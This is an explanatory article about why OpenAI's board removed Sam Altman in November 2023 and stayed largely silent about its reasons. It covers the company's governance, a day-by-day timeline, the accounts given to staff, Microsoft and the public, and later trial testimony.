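# The OpenAI board's silence about why it removed Sam Altman in 2023

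## The board, the chief executive and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in a short statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. During those five days, the directors did not give the staff, the public or Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company, any example of what he had not been candid about. People have argued since about why the directors kept quiet and whether their silence led to the decision being reversed.

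### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. A nonprofit of this kind has no owners. OpenAI's founding papers, which it filed with California's attorney general in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), rule out shares and dedicate its property to charitable purposes.

Because research on large AI systems needed more money than donors were giving, OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary in March 2019 that could take investment. Returns were capped, at 100 times the amount invested for the first round of investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to its Charter, a published statement of its mission, came before their financial stake, even if they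 lost all of it. A large purple box at the start of the paperwork drew attention to this condition. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, "benefits all of humanity".

The directors owed their fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, to OpenAI's mission and not to shareholders. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. Venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global had no say either, as Confino (2023) explained that week in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote directors out, but at OpenAI only the directors could remove a director.

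The directors could also remove Altman quickly. Under the bylaws of January 2016, they were the nonprofit's only members, and a majority of the members could remove a director "with or without cause" by signing a written consent, with no meeting or prior notice. The board could remove officers such as the chief executive, but acting without a meeting required every director's signature. This gave little protection to a chief executive who was also a director, because the majority could first remove him from the board and then sign unanimously without him. The bylaws did not require the directors to state a reason. OpenAI had probably amended these bylaws by 2023, since it listed eight directors in 2019 and the 2016 version allowed at most seven.

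In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a more conventional company in which the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% and appoints the directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Dismissing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of that company's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk, reported in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). The new threshold would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, since all three directors who did not work at OpenAI voted for it.

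### The people

Three directors (the investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd) left the board in 2023 before the vote to remove Altman, and nobody replaced them. That left six directors, so four votes made a majority. The BBC, in *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, called six an unusually small number for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

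Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI. Altman was its chief executive and public face, Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist and the only one of the three who voted to remove Altman. The other three were independent directors who held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. For the events of 17 to 21 November, "the board" here means Sutskever and the independent directors, because they had removed Altman and Brockman from it.

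Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran research, product and safety, and the board made her interim chief executive. Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, replaced her in that post after two days. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, was central to the negotiations over Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former senior executive at the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board that took over when Altman came back.

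### From the vote to Altman's return

The start of this timeline is based on a signed court exhibit and a timed account that Brockman posted on the night of the dismissal. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the exhibit. All times are Pacific.

- Thursday 16 November: the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a call at noon the next day.
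- Friday 17 November: Sutskever told Altman at noon, by video call, and told Brockman about 25 minutes later that he had lost his board seat; at around the same time the announcement, the board's statement that Altman was leaving, went up on OpenAI's website. Brockman resigned that day, and the press reported that three senior researchers had gone too.
- Saturday 18 November: Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and others lobbied for Altman's return. Reporters heard that the directors had been willing to resign and were now wavering.
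- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. That night the board appointed Shear instead.
- Monday 20 November: Nadella said that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. Nearly all the staff, Murati and Sutskever included, signed the employee letter, which threatened a mass departure unless the board resigned.
- Tuesday 21 November: the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board made up of Taylor, the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the one director to stay on.
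- Wednesday 22 November: Altman was chief executive again, though without a seat on the board until March 2024.

### Who had a stake in an explanation

OpenAI had about 770 employees that week. Their jobs depended on the company's survival. So did a good deal of money for many of them, because a pending tender offer would let staff sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Most employees also turned out to want Altman back as chief executive.

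Microsoft had $13 billion at risk and had built OpenAI's technology into many of its products. Nadella heard of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, and told Bloomberg the following Monday that "surprises are bad." A smaller investor, speaking anonymously to Fortune (2023), said that the board had not kept investors informed. Customers who had built services on OpenAI's models did not know whether the company would still be operating in a month. Under the Charter, the directors' primary duty was to "humanity", and a member of the public who took that literally might expect the board to explain why it had removed Altman.

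The bylaws gave none of these groups a right to be told. They required information to be shared only among the directors, who could inspect the books and were entitled to 48 hours' notice of a special meeting, but to no notice of a written consent. The nonprofit also had to file annual financial reports with the attorney general of California, who supervises charities there, and an information return with the federal tax authority. Neither filing requires a board to explain why it removed an officer. Any right Microsoft had to advance warning would have had to come from its contracts, since OpenAI's structure gave it none.

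A board with no duty to explain itself can still need people to believe it. Karen Brenner, who directs law and business programmes at New York University's business school, told Confino that OpenAI's funders had little formal voice in its governance but "a lot to say because they provide the capital". Microsoft also supplied the computing power on which OpenAI's systems ran. Employees could not remove directors, but they could all leave at once. The directors were legally entitled to say nothing to any of these groups, but that does not settle whether they could stay silent and keep the support OpenAI needed.

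### How the record grew, and what each part is worth

The earliest explanations came from unnamed sources. By the end of the first weekend, *AI coup* (2023), an article on the technology news site SiliconANGLE, had gathered several of them. According to some reports, Sutskever and others on the board thought Altman was moving too fast for safety. The journalist Kara Swisher's sources first described a split between OpenAI's profit-minded and nonprofit-minded camps, and later that evening said that directors found Altman manipulative. These accounts are compatible, and any of them may be partly right. But readers could not tell whether a source had been present at the decision or had heard about it from a colleague, or which side wanted the story published. Such reports are good evidence of what people around OpenAI believed that weekend, but much weaker evidence of why four directors removed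 Altman.

Named accounts came later than anonymous ones. Toner was speaking publicly by 7 December 2023, the date of Robison (2023), *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. In May 2024 she gave a much fuller account in an interview, the subject of Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Unlike an anonymous source, she was staking her reputation on her account, but she was also defending her own vote, and nobody cross-examined her.

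The law firm WilmerHale's review of the removal, which drew on dozens of interviews, might have settled many questions. But the new board had commissioned the review, and in March 2024 it published only a summary. The summary attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" without explaining what had caused it, as Fortune (2024) pointed out. Books and long magazine reconstructions followed in 2025 and 2026. They drew on interviews with many more people than a reporter can reach in a weekend and could compare different accounts, though much of their sourcing remained anonymous.

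The participants testified under oath in a lawsuit about a different matter. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. Lawyers for both sides in *Musk v. Altman* took depositions, which are sworn interviews before trial that may later be read or played in court. At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, the jurors heard from Toner and McCauley, as Fortune (2026) reported, and saw Murati on video. Altman also testified, as did Sutskever, who said he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

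Testimony is better evidence than an interview because lying under oath is a crime and the witness faces opposing lawyers who have the emails. It still has weaknesses, and the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken on 1 October 2025, has most of the usual ones. Nearly two years after the events, Sutskever could not remember when the independent directors had asked him for the Sutskever memo, the document of complaints about Altman that he sent them before the vote. He conceded that he had had only second-hand knowledge of one of the complaints. At several points his lawyer told him not to answer, in some cases citing attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential exchanges with lawyers out of evidence unless the client waives it. Only part of the transcript is public.

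Trial reports also need to be read with attention to who is speaking. On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer suggested to Altman that McCauley had accused him of creating a "toxic culture of lying". Altman replied that he was not aware of it "in those words". The exchange, from the courtroom notes in KTVU's *Live updates*, is evidence of Altman's answer but not of what McCauley said, and the judge instructed the jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts.

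Papers and messages from the week itself are in some ways the best evidence, because nobody wrote them with the later argument in mind. They help to date the decision, for example. In March 2024 Fortune still reported that the board removed Altman at a virtual meeting on 17 November. A later inside account, summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, put the vote on the 16th, and the signed document among the trial exhibits supports that date. The board had already made its decision when Altman learned of it on the Friday call. Messages can also mislead readers who infer too much from them. The 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged between the Sunday evening and the Monday morning establish what Murati told Altman about the board, but they are only indirect evidence of what the directors told her.

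The lawsuit ended without a finding on whether Altman had misled the board. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations (the legal deadline for bringing a claim) had run out. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The 2023 removal had come into the case only as evidence, and the lawyers at Sutskever's deposition had argued over how much of it was relevant. Former directors had testified that Altman was not truthful with them. Altman had testified that he was "not trying to deceive the Board" and regretted what he called misunderstandings.

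## What the directors told staff, Microsoft and the public

The directors gave their public reasons for removing Altman in two sentences on 17 November, and they mostly repeated those reasons over the next five days. Staff, executives, Microsoft and Altman all asked for more detail. The directors told a few people slightly more than they told the public, but there is no sign that they gave any of them a written example of what Altman had done.

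### The announcement

OpenAI's (2023) announcement is about 430 words long. More than 140 words are about Murati, whom the directors called "exceptionally qualified" to step in, and 45 are about why Altman was leaving. The directors thanked Altman for his "many contributions". They gave no reason for removing Brockman as chairman, and wrote that he would keep his job at the company.

The directors wrote that Altman's departure followed a "deliberative review process by the board". A reader would gather that they had taken their time and examined something. They did not disclose who took part, how long it lasted or whether Altman had a chance to answer. Altman and Brockman, who were also directors, learned of the decision only after the other four had made it. News reports soon described the process in firmer terms than the board had used. O'Brien (2023), writing for the Associated Press,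 reported that OpenAI had pushed Altman out "after a review found" that he was not consistently candid, which sounds like an inquiry with findings.

Later evidence supports the word "deliberative" better than the word "review". Directors had begun discussing Altman's removal earlier that autumn, according to a source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), and some senior executives had brought them complaints. But Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer also goes through the colleagues he had named in his memo as witnesses or as people worth talking to. Sutskever had not checked the memo's claims with those she asked him about, and he could recall no discussion among the directors about speaking to any of them.

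The board concluded that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The claim covers more than one occasion and concerns what he told the directors, rather than investors or customers. It leaves open whether he lied or merely left things out, what the subject was, how often it happened and whether he meant to mislead.

Sutskever told the jury in May 2026 that the directors had chosen the phrase "not consistently candid" carefully, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's running courtroom report (Lopatto, 2026). On the first page of his memo, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The announcement described a lack of candour instead of lying, and omitted the complaints about how Altman treated executives. The vagueness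 was therefore at least partly deliberate, although the directors could have had several motives, from legal caution to ordinary courtesy.

The board said Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". This was its explanation of why the matter justified dismissal, since part-time directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know and cannot supervise a company about which they are misinformed. The directors did not identify a responsibility they had been unable to exercise or a decision that had gone wrong as a result. Near the end of the announcement, they said their "fundamental governance responsibility" was to the mission and the Charter. SiliconANGLE took this as a possible hint that the quarrel was about safety, though someone who suspected a financial scandal could also have read it as confirmation.

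### What Altman heard

Altman testified that he learned no more from the noon call than the public learned from the website. The directors told him that he had not been consistently candid and that they would not get into why, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge. He also told the jury he warned them that a blog post would cause chaos and called it "a terrible way to execute" the decision. They replied that it was too late to stop.

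Altman had an interest in this version, since he was a defendant and an ignored warning makes the directors look reckless. What Brockman wrote that night, for both of them, supports Altman's account of the missing reasons: they were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened". Brockman also wrote that Sutskever had told Altman on the call that the news was going out very soon, which fits the reply that it was too late. The account of the warning relies on Altman's memory two and a half years later.

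Altman told the jury that he doubted whether lack of candour was "the full reason", and added that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning", according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. The second remark does little to support the first. By Saturday morning senior researchers had resigned, and investors were lobbying for his return that day. Directors under that pressure might well reopen talks with a man they still distrusted.

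### What staff heard on Friday and Saturday

OpenAI's managers learned of Altman's removal from the public announcement, except for Murati, who had known since Thursday night, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The directors asked her to become interim chief executive without telling her why they were dismissing Altman, according to the journalist Keach Hagey's reconstruction, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #12*. She therefore could not explain to employees why she had the job. Murati testified that the board "wasn't transparent with regard to firing Sam" and had not followed a process that people could trust, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported for The Verge.

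Sutskever took employees' questions at a hastily called all-hands meeting after the announcement. At least two people asked him whether the dismissal amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript described in The Information's *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'* (2023). Sutskever said he could understand the choice of the word "coup" but disagreed with it. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said. When someone asked whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern the most important company in the world, he conceded there was "a not ideal element to it".

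Staff now knew that at least one director saw the dismissal as a matter of the mission, but they still did not know what Altman had done. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, which dates the meeting to the Saturday, reported that some employees thought the remark suggested a worry that OpenAI was developing AI too fast.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo, which Axios printed in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that the executives had since had "multiple conversations with the board" to understand its reasons and process. He said he could now state "definitively" that the board had not acted in response to malfeasance, or to anything related to OpenAI's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He described what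 had happened as "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board".

Lightcap had narrowed the possible reasons for Altman's removal more in one paragraph than the directors had in their whole announcement. But he was not a director, and his account of their motives came from conversations in which the executives were trying to change the outcome. His summary was also much gentler than theirs. He described a breakdown in communication, which can happen without either side being at fault, whereas the directors had blamed Altman.

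Lightcap's memo ruled out the scandal that some had assumed lay behind the board's harsh public statement, but it gave no other reason for the dismissal. This helps explain why employees found it harder to accept on Saturday than on Friday. Lightcap also told employees that the executives shared their concerns about how the board had handled the matter.

Later messages from management were about whether Altman would return. On Saturday night, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to employees that the company was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would come back (Fortune, 2023).

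### What the executives asked for

The senior executives, who had more access to the directors that weekend than anyone else, asked them for examples but did not get what they wanted. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors "failed to persuade executives and employees that he should be replaced". An OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the whole senior leadership team had asked for Altman to return and the board to resign.

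Sutskever described one of these meetings in his deposition. The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner saying something to the effect that it would be consistent, perhaps more directly. A company lawyer had also warned the directors about their own legal duties.

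People who asked what Altman had done learned from Toner's answer only that at least one director did not regard the company's survival as decisive. Her answer can be defended as a reading of OpenAI's founding documents, since the directors owed their duty to the mission and a nonprofit's mission can in principle outlive its company. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, though in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

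### Two spoken examples and a memo on Sunday

Business Insider reported that week, citing an unnamed source, that Sutskever had given employees two explanations for Altman's removal on Sunday 19 November. One was that Altman had given two people at OpenAI the same project. The other was that he had given two directors different opinions about the same employee. The employees were reportedly unconvinced.

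Both explanations resemble later complaints that named the people involved. When Sutskever was asked in his deposition what the lie was in an episode involving Jakub Pachocki, then OpenAI's director of research, he said Altman "was telling me and Jakub conflicting things" about how the company would be run. In Hagey's account, as summarised by Mowshowitz, Altman had promised each man that he could direct the company's research, and OpenAI lost months of work because of the confusion. The other explanation looks like a disguised version of Altman's attempt to remove Toner from the board in October 2023. Bloomberg's sources said that during that attempt he had misrepresented directors' views of her to one another. OpenAI's spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

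If these matches are right, Sutskever had told employees about two of the complaints that mattered most to the directors, but made them sound like ordinary office friction, such as two people being given the same project. It is more serious for a chief executive to promise two senior scientists the same authority, or to misquote one director to another in order to remove a third, but nobody could have worked out from what Sutskever reportedly said that these were the complaints.

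That night, all four directors, including Sutskever, signed the memo to staff that named Shear as interim chief executive and explained Altman's removal. They defended the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI", according to The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023). Their main reason was that "Sam's behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They wrote that he had "lost the trust of the board of directors" and that any chief executive had to be honest with the board.

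The memo went slightly further than the announcement. It criticized Altman's "behavior", a broader term than "communications", and its mention of honesty came closer to accusing him of lying. But the directors cited no incident. After two days of resignations and negotiations, and a second change of chief executive, the board was asking employees to accept much the same conclusion they had already rejected on Friday.

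### The employee letter

The employee letter went out the next day, Monday 20 November. Its signatories accused the directors of lacking the competence to oversee OpenAI and of negotiating in bad faith. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they also wrote that the leadership team had "carefully listened to your concerns", but that "you have never provided any written evidence" despite many requests for specific facts.

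The signatories acknowledged that the directors had voiced concerns and that the executives had heard them. They objected that nothing had come in writing and nothing was specific enough to check, though people often remember them as complaining that the board had explained nothing. Their objection is consistent with the two examples given aloud on Sunday and with a memo that described no incidents.

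Sources give different numbers of signatures, mainly because the total kept rising:

- More than 500 in the early reports, such as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. That was about two-thirds of the staff.
- At least 725 of about 770 by Tuesday 21 November, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023), or 94%.
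- 737 of 770, or 96%, in Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The same article carries a picture of the letter captioned with the earlier figure of more than 500.

It is unclear from these figures how many of the people who threatened to leave did so because of the lack of evidence. The letter also raised other grievances, and its signatories had jobs and a share sale at stake. Sutskever signed it too, after apologising on social media for his part in the dismissal. Staff had put growing pressure on him all weekend, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and he did not say he would leave the board.

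On Monday night Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, told employees in a memo that management was in touch with Altman, Shear and the board, "but they are not prepared to give us a final response this evening". Business Today's *OpenAI In 'Intense Discussions' To Unify Company* (2023) quoted the memo, citing Bloomberg. The response concerned who would run the company. By then the staff, who had earlier asked for the board's reasons, were mainly demanding that the directors resign.

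### What Microsoft and the other investors heard

Nadella had about a minute's notice of the announcement. Someone pulled him out of a meeting to tell him, according to Windows Central's *It was sort of amateur city*. Other investors found out from social media, The New York Times reported, and the board gave investors no further information over the weekend.

Nadella told the jury under oath on 11 May 2026 that he had been "pretty surprised, to say the least", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He said a director should have contacted him first because he headed OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. He spoke to directors afterwards, and Murati testified that he had met the board. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* quotes his testimony that "it was amateur city as far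 as I'm concerned" and that when he asked the directors why they had fired Altman, they "never gave me a specific answer".

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried to show that Nadella had known the reason all along. Molo suggested to him that the phrase "not consistently candid" in the announcement was a "pretty definitive statement as to why they fired him". Nadella agreed that a lack of candour would be grounds for dismissing a chief executive.

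Both men were partly right. The directors had named a kind of misconduct that can justify a dismissal. But a chief executive can be less than consistently candid by forgetting to mention a minor contract or by concealing a fraud. Microsoft, with $13 billion at risk, had to decide within a weekend whether to support the board or Altman, and the announcement gave Nadella no way to judge how serious the offence was.

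Nadella's testimony helped Microsoft, a defendant that Musk accused of aiding OpenAI in abandoning its charitable purpose. Microsoft's decision to side with Altman is easier to excuse if the board never explained the firing than if Microsoft heard the evidence and ignored it. But The New York Times reported during the crisis, months before the lawsuit, that investors lacked information.

Nadella's remark about jealousy is weaker evidence. According to the Windows Central headline, he believes the directors fired Altman out of jealousy, but his quoted testimony was "There may have been some jealousy coming through." Nadella had asked for the reason and had not been given it, so this was a guess.

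### What the public heard

On the Friday, OpenAI declined to tell the Associated Press what Altman's alleged lack of candour had been about. The directors published nothing further under their own names that weekend, and the public learned of their Sunday memo only because reporters obtained it. On Monday, Platformer observed that the official explanations had "proliferated" while the reason for the dismissal remained as confusing as it had been on Friday. Readers had the announcement, Sutskever's appeal to the mission, Lightcap's reference to a breakdown in communication, and the memo about transparency. These explanations did not strictly contradict one another, but they differed in emphasis, so people could choose the one that suited what they already thought.

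On Monday, Shear dismissed speculation that the board had removed Altman in a dispute over the safety of powerful AI models, RTÉ's *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* reported. He wrote on X that he had checked the reasoning before he took the job, and that the board had not acted over any "specific disagreement on safety". He did not tell the public what the reason was. His wording does not exclude a more general worry about safety among directors who could not trust what Altman told them, even if they had not quarrelled with him over a particular product.

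Shear's post implies that the directors had told him something, but it is hard to tell how much. Sources told reporters that week that Shear was also asking the board for evidence to support the dismissal, and was prepared to leave if he did not get it. This claim is anonymous and second-hand, so it should carry little weight by itself. Still, it would make sense for a newcomer to accept a summary of the reasons on Sunday and want documents by Tuesday, when more than nine in ten of his employees were threatening to resign.

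The fullest explanation of the week came on Tuesday 21 November, the day of the agreement on Altman's return, from an unnamed person "familiar with the board's thinking" cited in Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*. According to this person, no single incident led to the dismissal, but most of the board had come to feel that they could not trust Altman to be fully candid. They believed that they could not oversee the safe development of increasingly capable AI without being able to rely on what he told them. The person also said that the technology had not made the sudden leap that some people outside OpenAI had guessed at.

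This explanation reconciles Sutskever's description of the dismissal as a duty to the mission with Lightcap's and Shear's denials that a safety dispute lay behind it. Toner's 2026 testimony also supports it. She said there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*) and described a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty and candour. The unnamed source had told the public what the former directors later said under oath, but gave no example and spoke when the board had almost lost.

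The same person told Axios that the directors had expected an outside campaign against their decision, but not that employees would object almost unanimously. Sutskever, one of the directors, said in his deposition that he had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". Directors who did not expect a staff revolt had less reason to prepare an explanation for employees.

### The bargaining over a public statement

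Altman and the directors were also negotiating privately over what each side would say in public and when. The main account, which Bloomberg published on 8 December 2023, is based on unnamed people familiar with the talks.

At one point Altman offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for Toner's removal from the board. That October dispute had begun with a research paper she co-wrote that criticised OpenAI's safety practices. One person told Bloomberg that the directors worried an apology for one incident might make it sound like the sole reason for the dismissal, when they believed the problems went deeper.

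The directors' worry was reasonable, because their case rested on several incidents together and a reader who knew of only one would have judged the whole dismissal by it. But the apology would have given the public the concrete example it lacked. Because it would have come from Altman himself, nobody could have accused the directors of inventing the incident or betraying a source. They could have asked to add a sentence saying that it was one of several. Bloomberg does not report whether they did, or whether Altman would have agreed.

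Altman also wanted the directors to issue a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, but they refused. Such a statement would have been hard to reconcile with the announcement, which they had defended in writing on Sunday night, and would have left them with no public justification for the vote. Altman got his job back within days without the statement.

Neither side had accepted the other's preferred wording, so the announcement remained the board's only formal public explanation. When Bloomberg asked again in December, the board declined to elaborate, citing the independent investigation that the law firm WilmerHale was about to lead.

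### The exchanges, audience by audience

| Audience | Date in November 2023 | What they asked | What they heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Friday 17 | Why the board was dismissing him | He had not been consistently candid; the directors would not go into details |
| Staff, at the all-hands meeting | Friday 17 (Saturday 18 in Platformer) | Whether this was a coup, and whether it was a good way to govern | Sutskever: the board was doing its duty to the mission |
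| The press | Friday 17 | What the lack of candour was about | OpenAI declined to answer |
| Microsoft | From Friday 17 | Specifically why the board had fired Altman | No specific answer, according to Nadella |
| Senior executives | From Friday 17 | Specific facts behind the allegations | Concerns in conversation, but no written evidence, according to the employee letter |
| Staff | Saturday 18 | What lay behind the dismissal | Lightcap: no malfeasance, but a breakdown in communication |
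| Staff | Sunday 19 | What Altman had done | Reportedly two spoken examples without names; then a memo about his "behavior and lack of transparency", with no incidents |
| The public | Monday 20 | Whether the dispute was about safety | Shear: not over any specific disagreement on safety |
| Staff, in the employee letter | Monday 20 | That the directors resign and bring Altman back | No final response that night, according to Makanju |
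| The public | Tuesday 21 | Why the board had acted | An unnamed source: no single incident, but a growing loss of trust |
| Altman, in negotiations | During the talks on his return | A statement clearing him; he also offered a public apology | The directors refused the statement and feared that the apology would mislead |

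## Four views of the silence

Within days of the dismissal, people were treating the directors' silence as evidence about the dismissal. Some concluded that the directors could not speak freely. Others thought the directors could have spoken freely and made a mistake by not doing so. Still others thought they had nothing convincing to say. A smaller group thought there was little silence to explain, because the board had given its reason on the first day.

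### The directors could not say more

Toner has given the fullest defence of the board's secrecy, in an interview on The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that once the four directors had decided to replace Altman, they expected him to "do everything in his power to undermine the board" if he got any hint of it. So they were "very careful, very deliberate" and told almost nobody in advance except their legal team.

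Her deposition gives some grounds for that fear. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts in which Toner described an April 2023 email from Altman suggesting that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product that used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed to rule out only people closely involved with a company that trained its own competing models, and Quora did not train any. Toner came to think that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively. By her account, Altman tried to push her out too that October. Four votes out of six was the narrowest possible majority, so Altman could block his removal by winning back just one of the four directors.

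This explains the secrecy before the vote better than the silence after it, though the two are connected. To prepare a detailed statement or recruit executives to defend it, the directors would have had to tell more people, most of whom worked for Altman. They told almost no one, so they began Friday with almost nobody ready to speak for them.

The directors' defenders usually cite three constraints on what the board could say after the announcement: legal advice, executives' complaints made in confidence, and the loss of Sutskever. The directors have said less about these constraints than their defenders have.

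Toner mentioned the legal team, but in her account of the dismissal she did not say that it had told the directors to keep quiet. The podcast's host, Bilawal Sidhu, said that someone had advised her to "keep mum", but he was talking about the investigation that followed Altman's return. Toner has described pressure from a lawyer during the crisis, but it was about the decision to dismiss Altman, not about whether to explain it. According to Fortune (2023), a lawyer for OpenAI told her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately.

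The claim that bad legal advice misled the board came up at the 2026 trial, according to *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026), an article for the legal news service Law360. AIChief's *Still Watching Tasha McCauley's Deposition?*, a short item based on The Verge's coverage, traces that impression to Toner's and McCauley's testimony. It adds that the evidence had not established whether the board took any legal advice on the dismissal. Toner's remark about telling the legal team suggests that lawyers were at least involved, but it does not show what they recommended.

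Toner told the podcast that in October 2023 two executives described experiences with Altman that they "hadn't felt comfortable sharing before", and sent screenshots. She also said that people at OpenAI were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. McCauley testified that senior leaders' concerns were among the board's "buckets of concerns" about Altman, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

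Neither woman mentioned a promise of confidentiality in those accounts. The closest thing to one is Hagey's report, relayed by Mowshowitz, that the directors felt unable to reveal that much of their information had come from Murati. This fits Toner's 2026 testimony, in which, Field reported, she complained that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much Murati's conversations with the directors had influenced the decision. Toner apparently thought Murati should be the one to tell them.

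The third constraint was Sutskever's change of sides. He testified that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He did not offer this as a reason for the board's silence, but others can infer a connection. Sutskever had written the memo on which the independent directors relied, so after he signed the employee letter, they would have been publishing accusations whose author now wanted Altman back. This could have constrained them only from Monday 20 November, after they had already been silent for a weekend. D'Angelo, the fourth director, appears to have given no public explanation of his own.

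Toner also doubted that examples would have persuaded people. She said Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any single incident, and the directors lost confidence in him only after years of this. McCauley testified that the directors were hearing reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." If those reports were accurate, the directors would have been making a complicated argument about a pattern of conduct to people who had already heard a much simpler story.

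### They could have explained themselves and should have

Mowshowitz thinks the directors were right to dismiss Altman but handled it disastrously. In *OpenAI #12*, he concludes that Altman's conduct "merited his firing", above all because Altman had tried to force a director out by lying to board members about what their colleagues had said. Mowshowitz does not dispute the reason given in the announcement, but objects that the directors did so little to make anyone believe it.

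Mowshowitz's main argument is that the directors had time to prepare an explanation. By Toner's account, they had been discussing Altman's removal for several weeks, and they had been unhappy with him for much longer. Mowshowitz argued after her 2024 interview that they could have used those weeks to get written statements from the two executives who had complained and to prepare further statements of their own, if only for staff and the most important outsiders. Their failure to do this puzzled him enough that he suspected part of the explanation was still hidden.

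Mowshowitz also doubts that the need to protect Murati explains what happened. It might explain why the directors did not tell employees where their information came from, but not why they withheld their reasons from Murati, who already knew what she had told them about Altman. Toner testified that Murati failed to see that she had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself". By Mowshowitz's reasoning, the directors should have made sure of her support before they voted.

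Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, reached a similar conclusion about the silence but disagreed about the dismissal. He thought the directors meant well, but he did not think Altman's conduct was serious enough to justify removing him. Achiam argued in 2024 that even if it had been, the directors owed a clear and convincing explanation to everyone with a stake in OpenAI, not only its employees.

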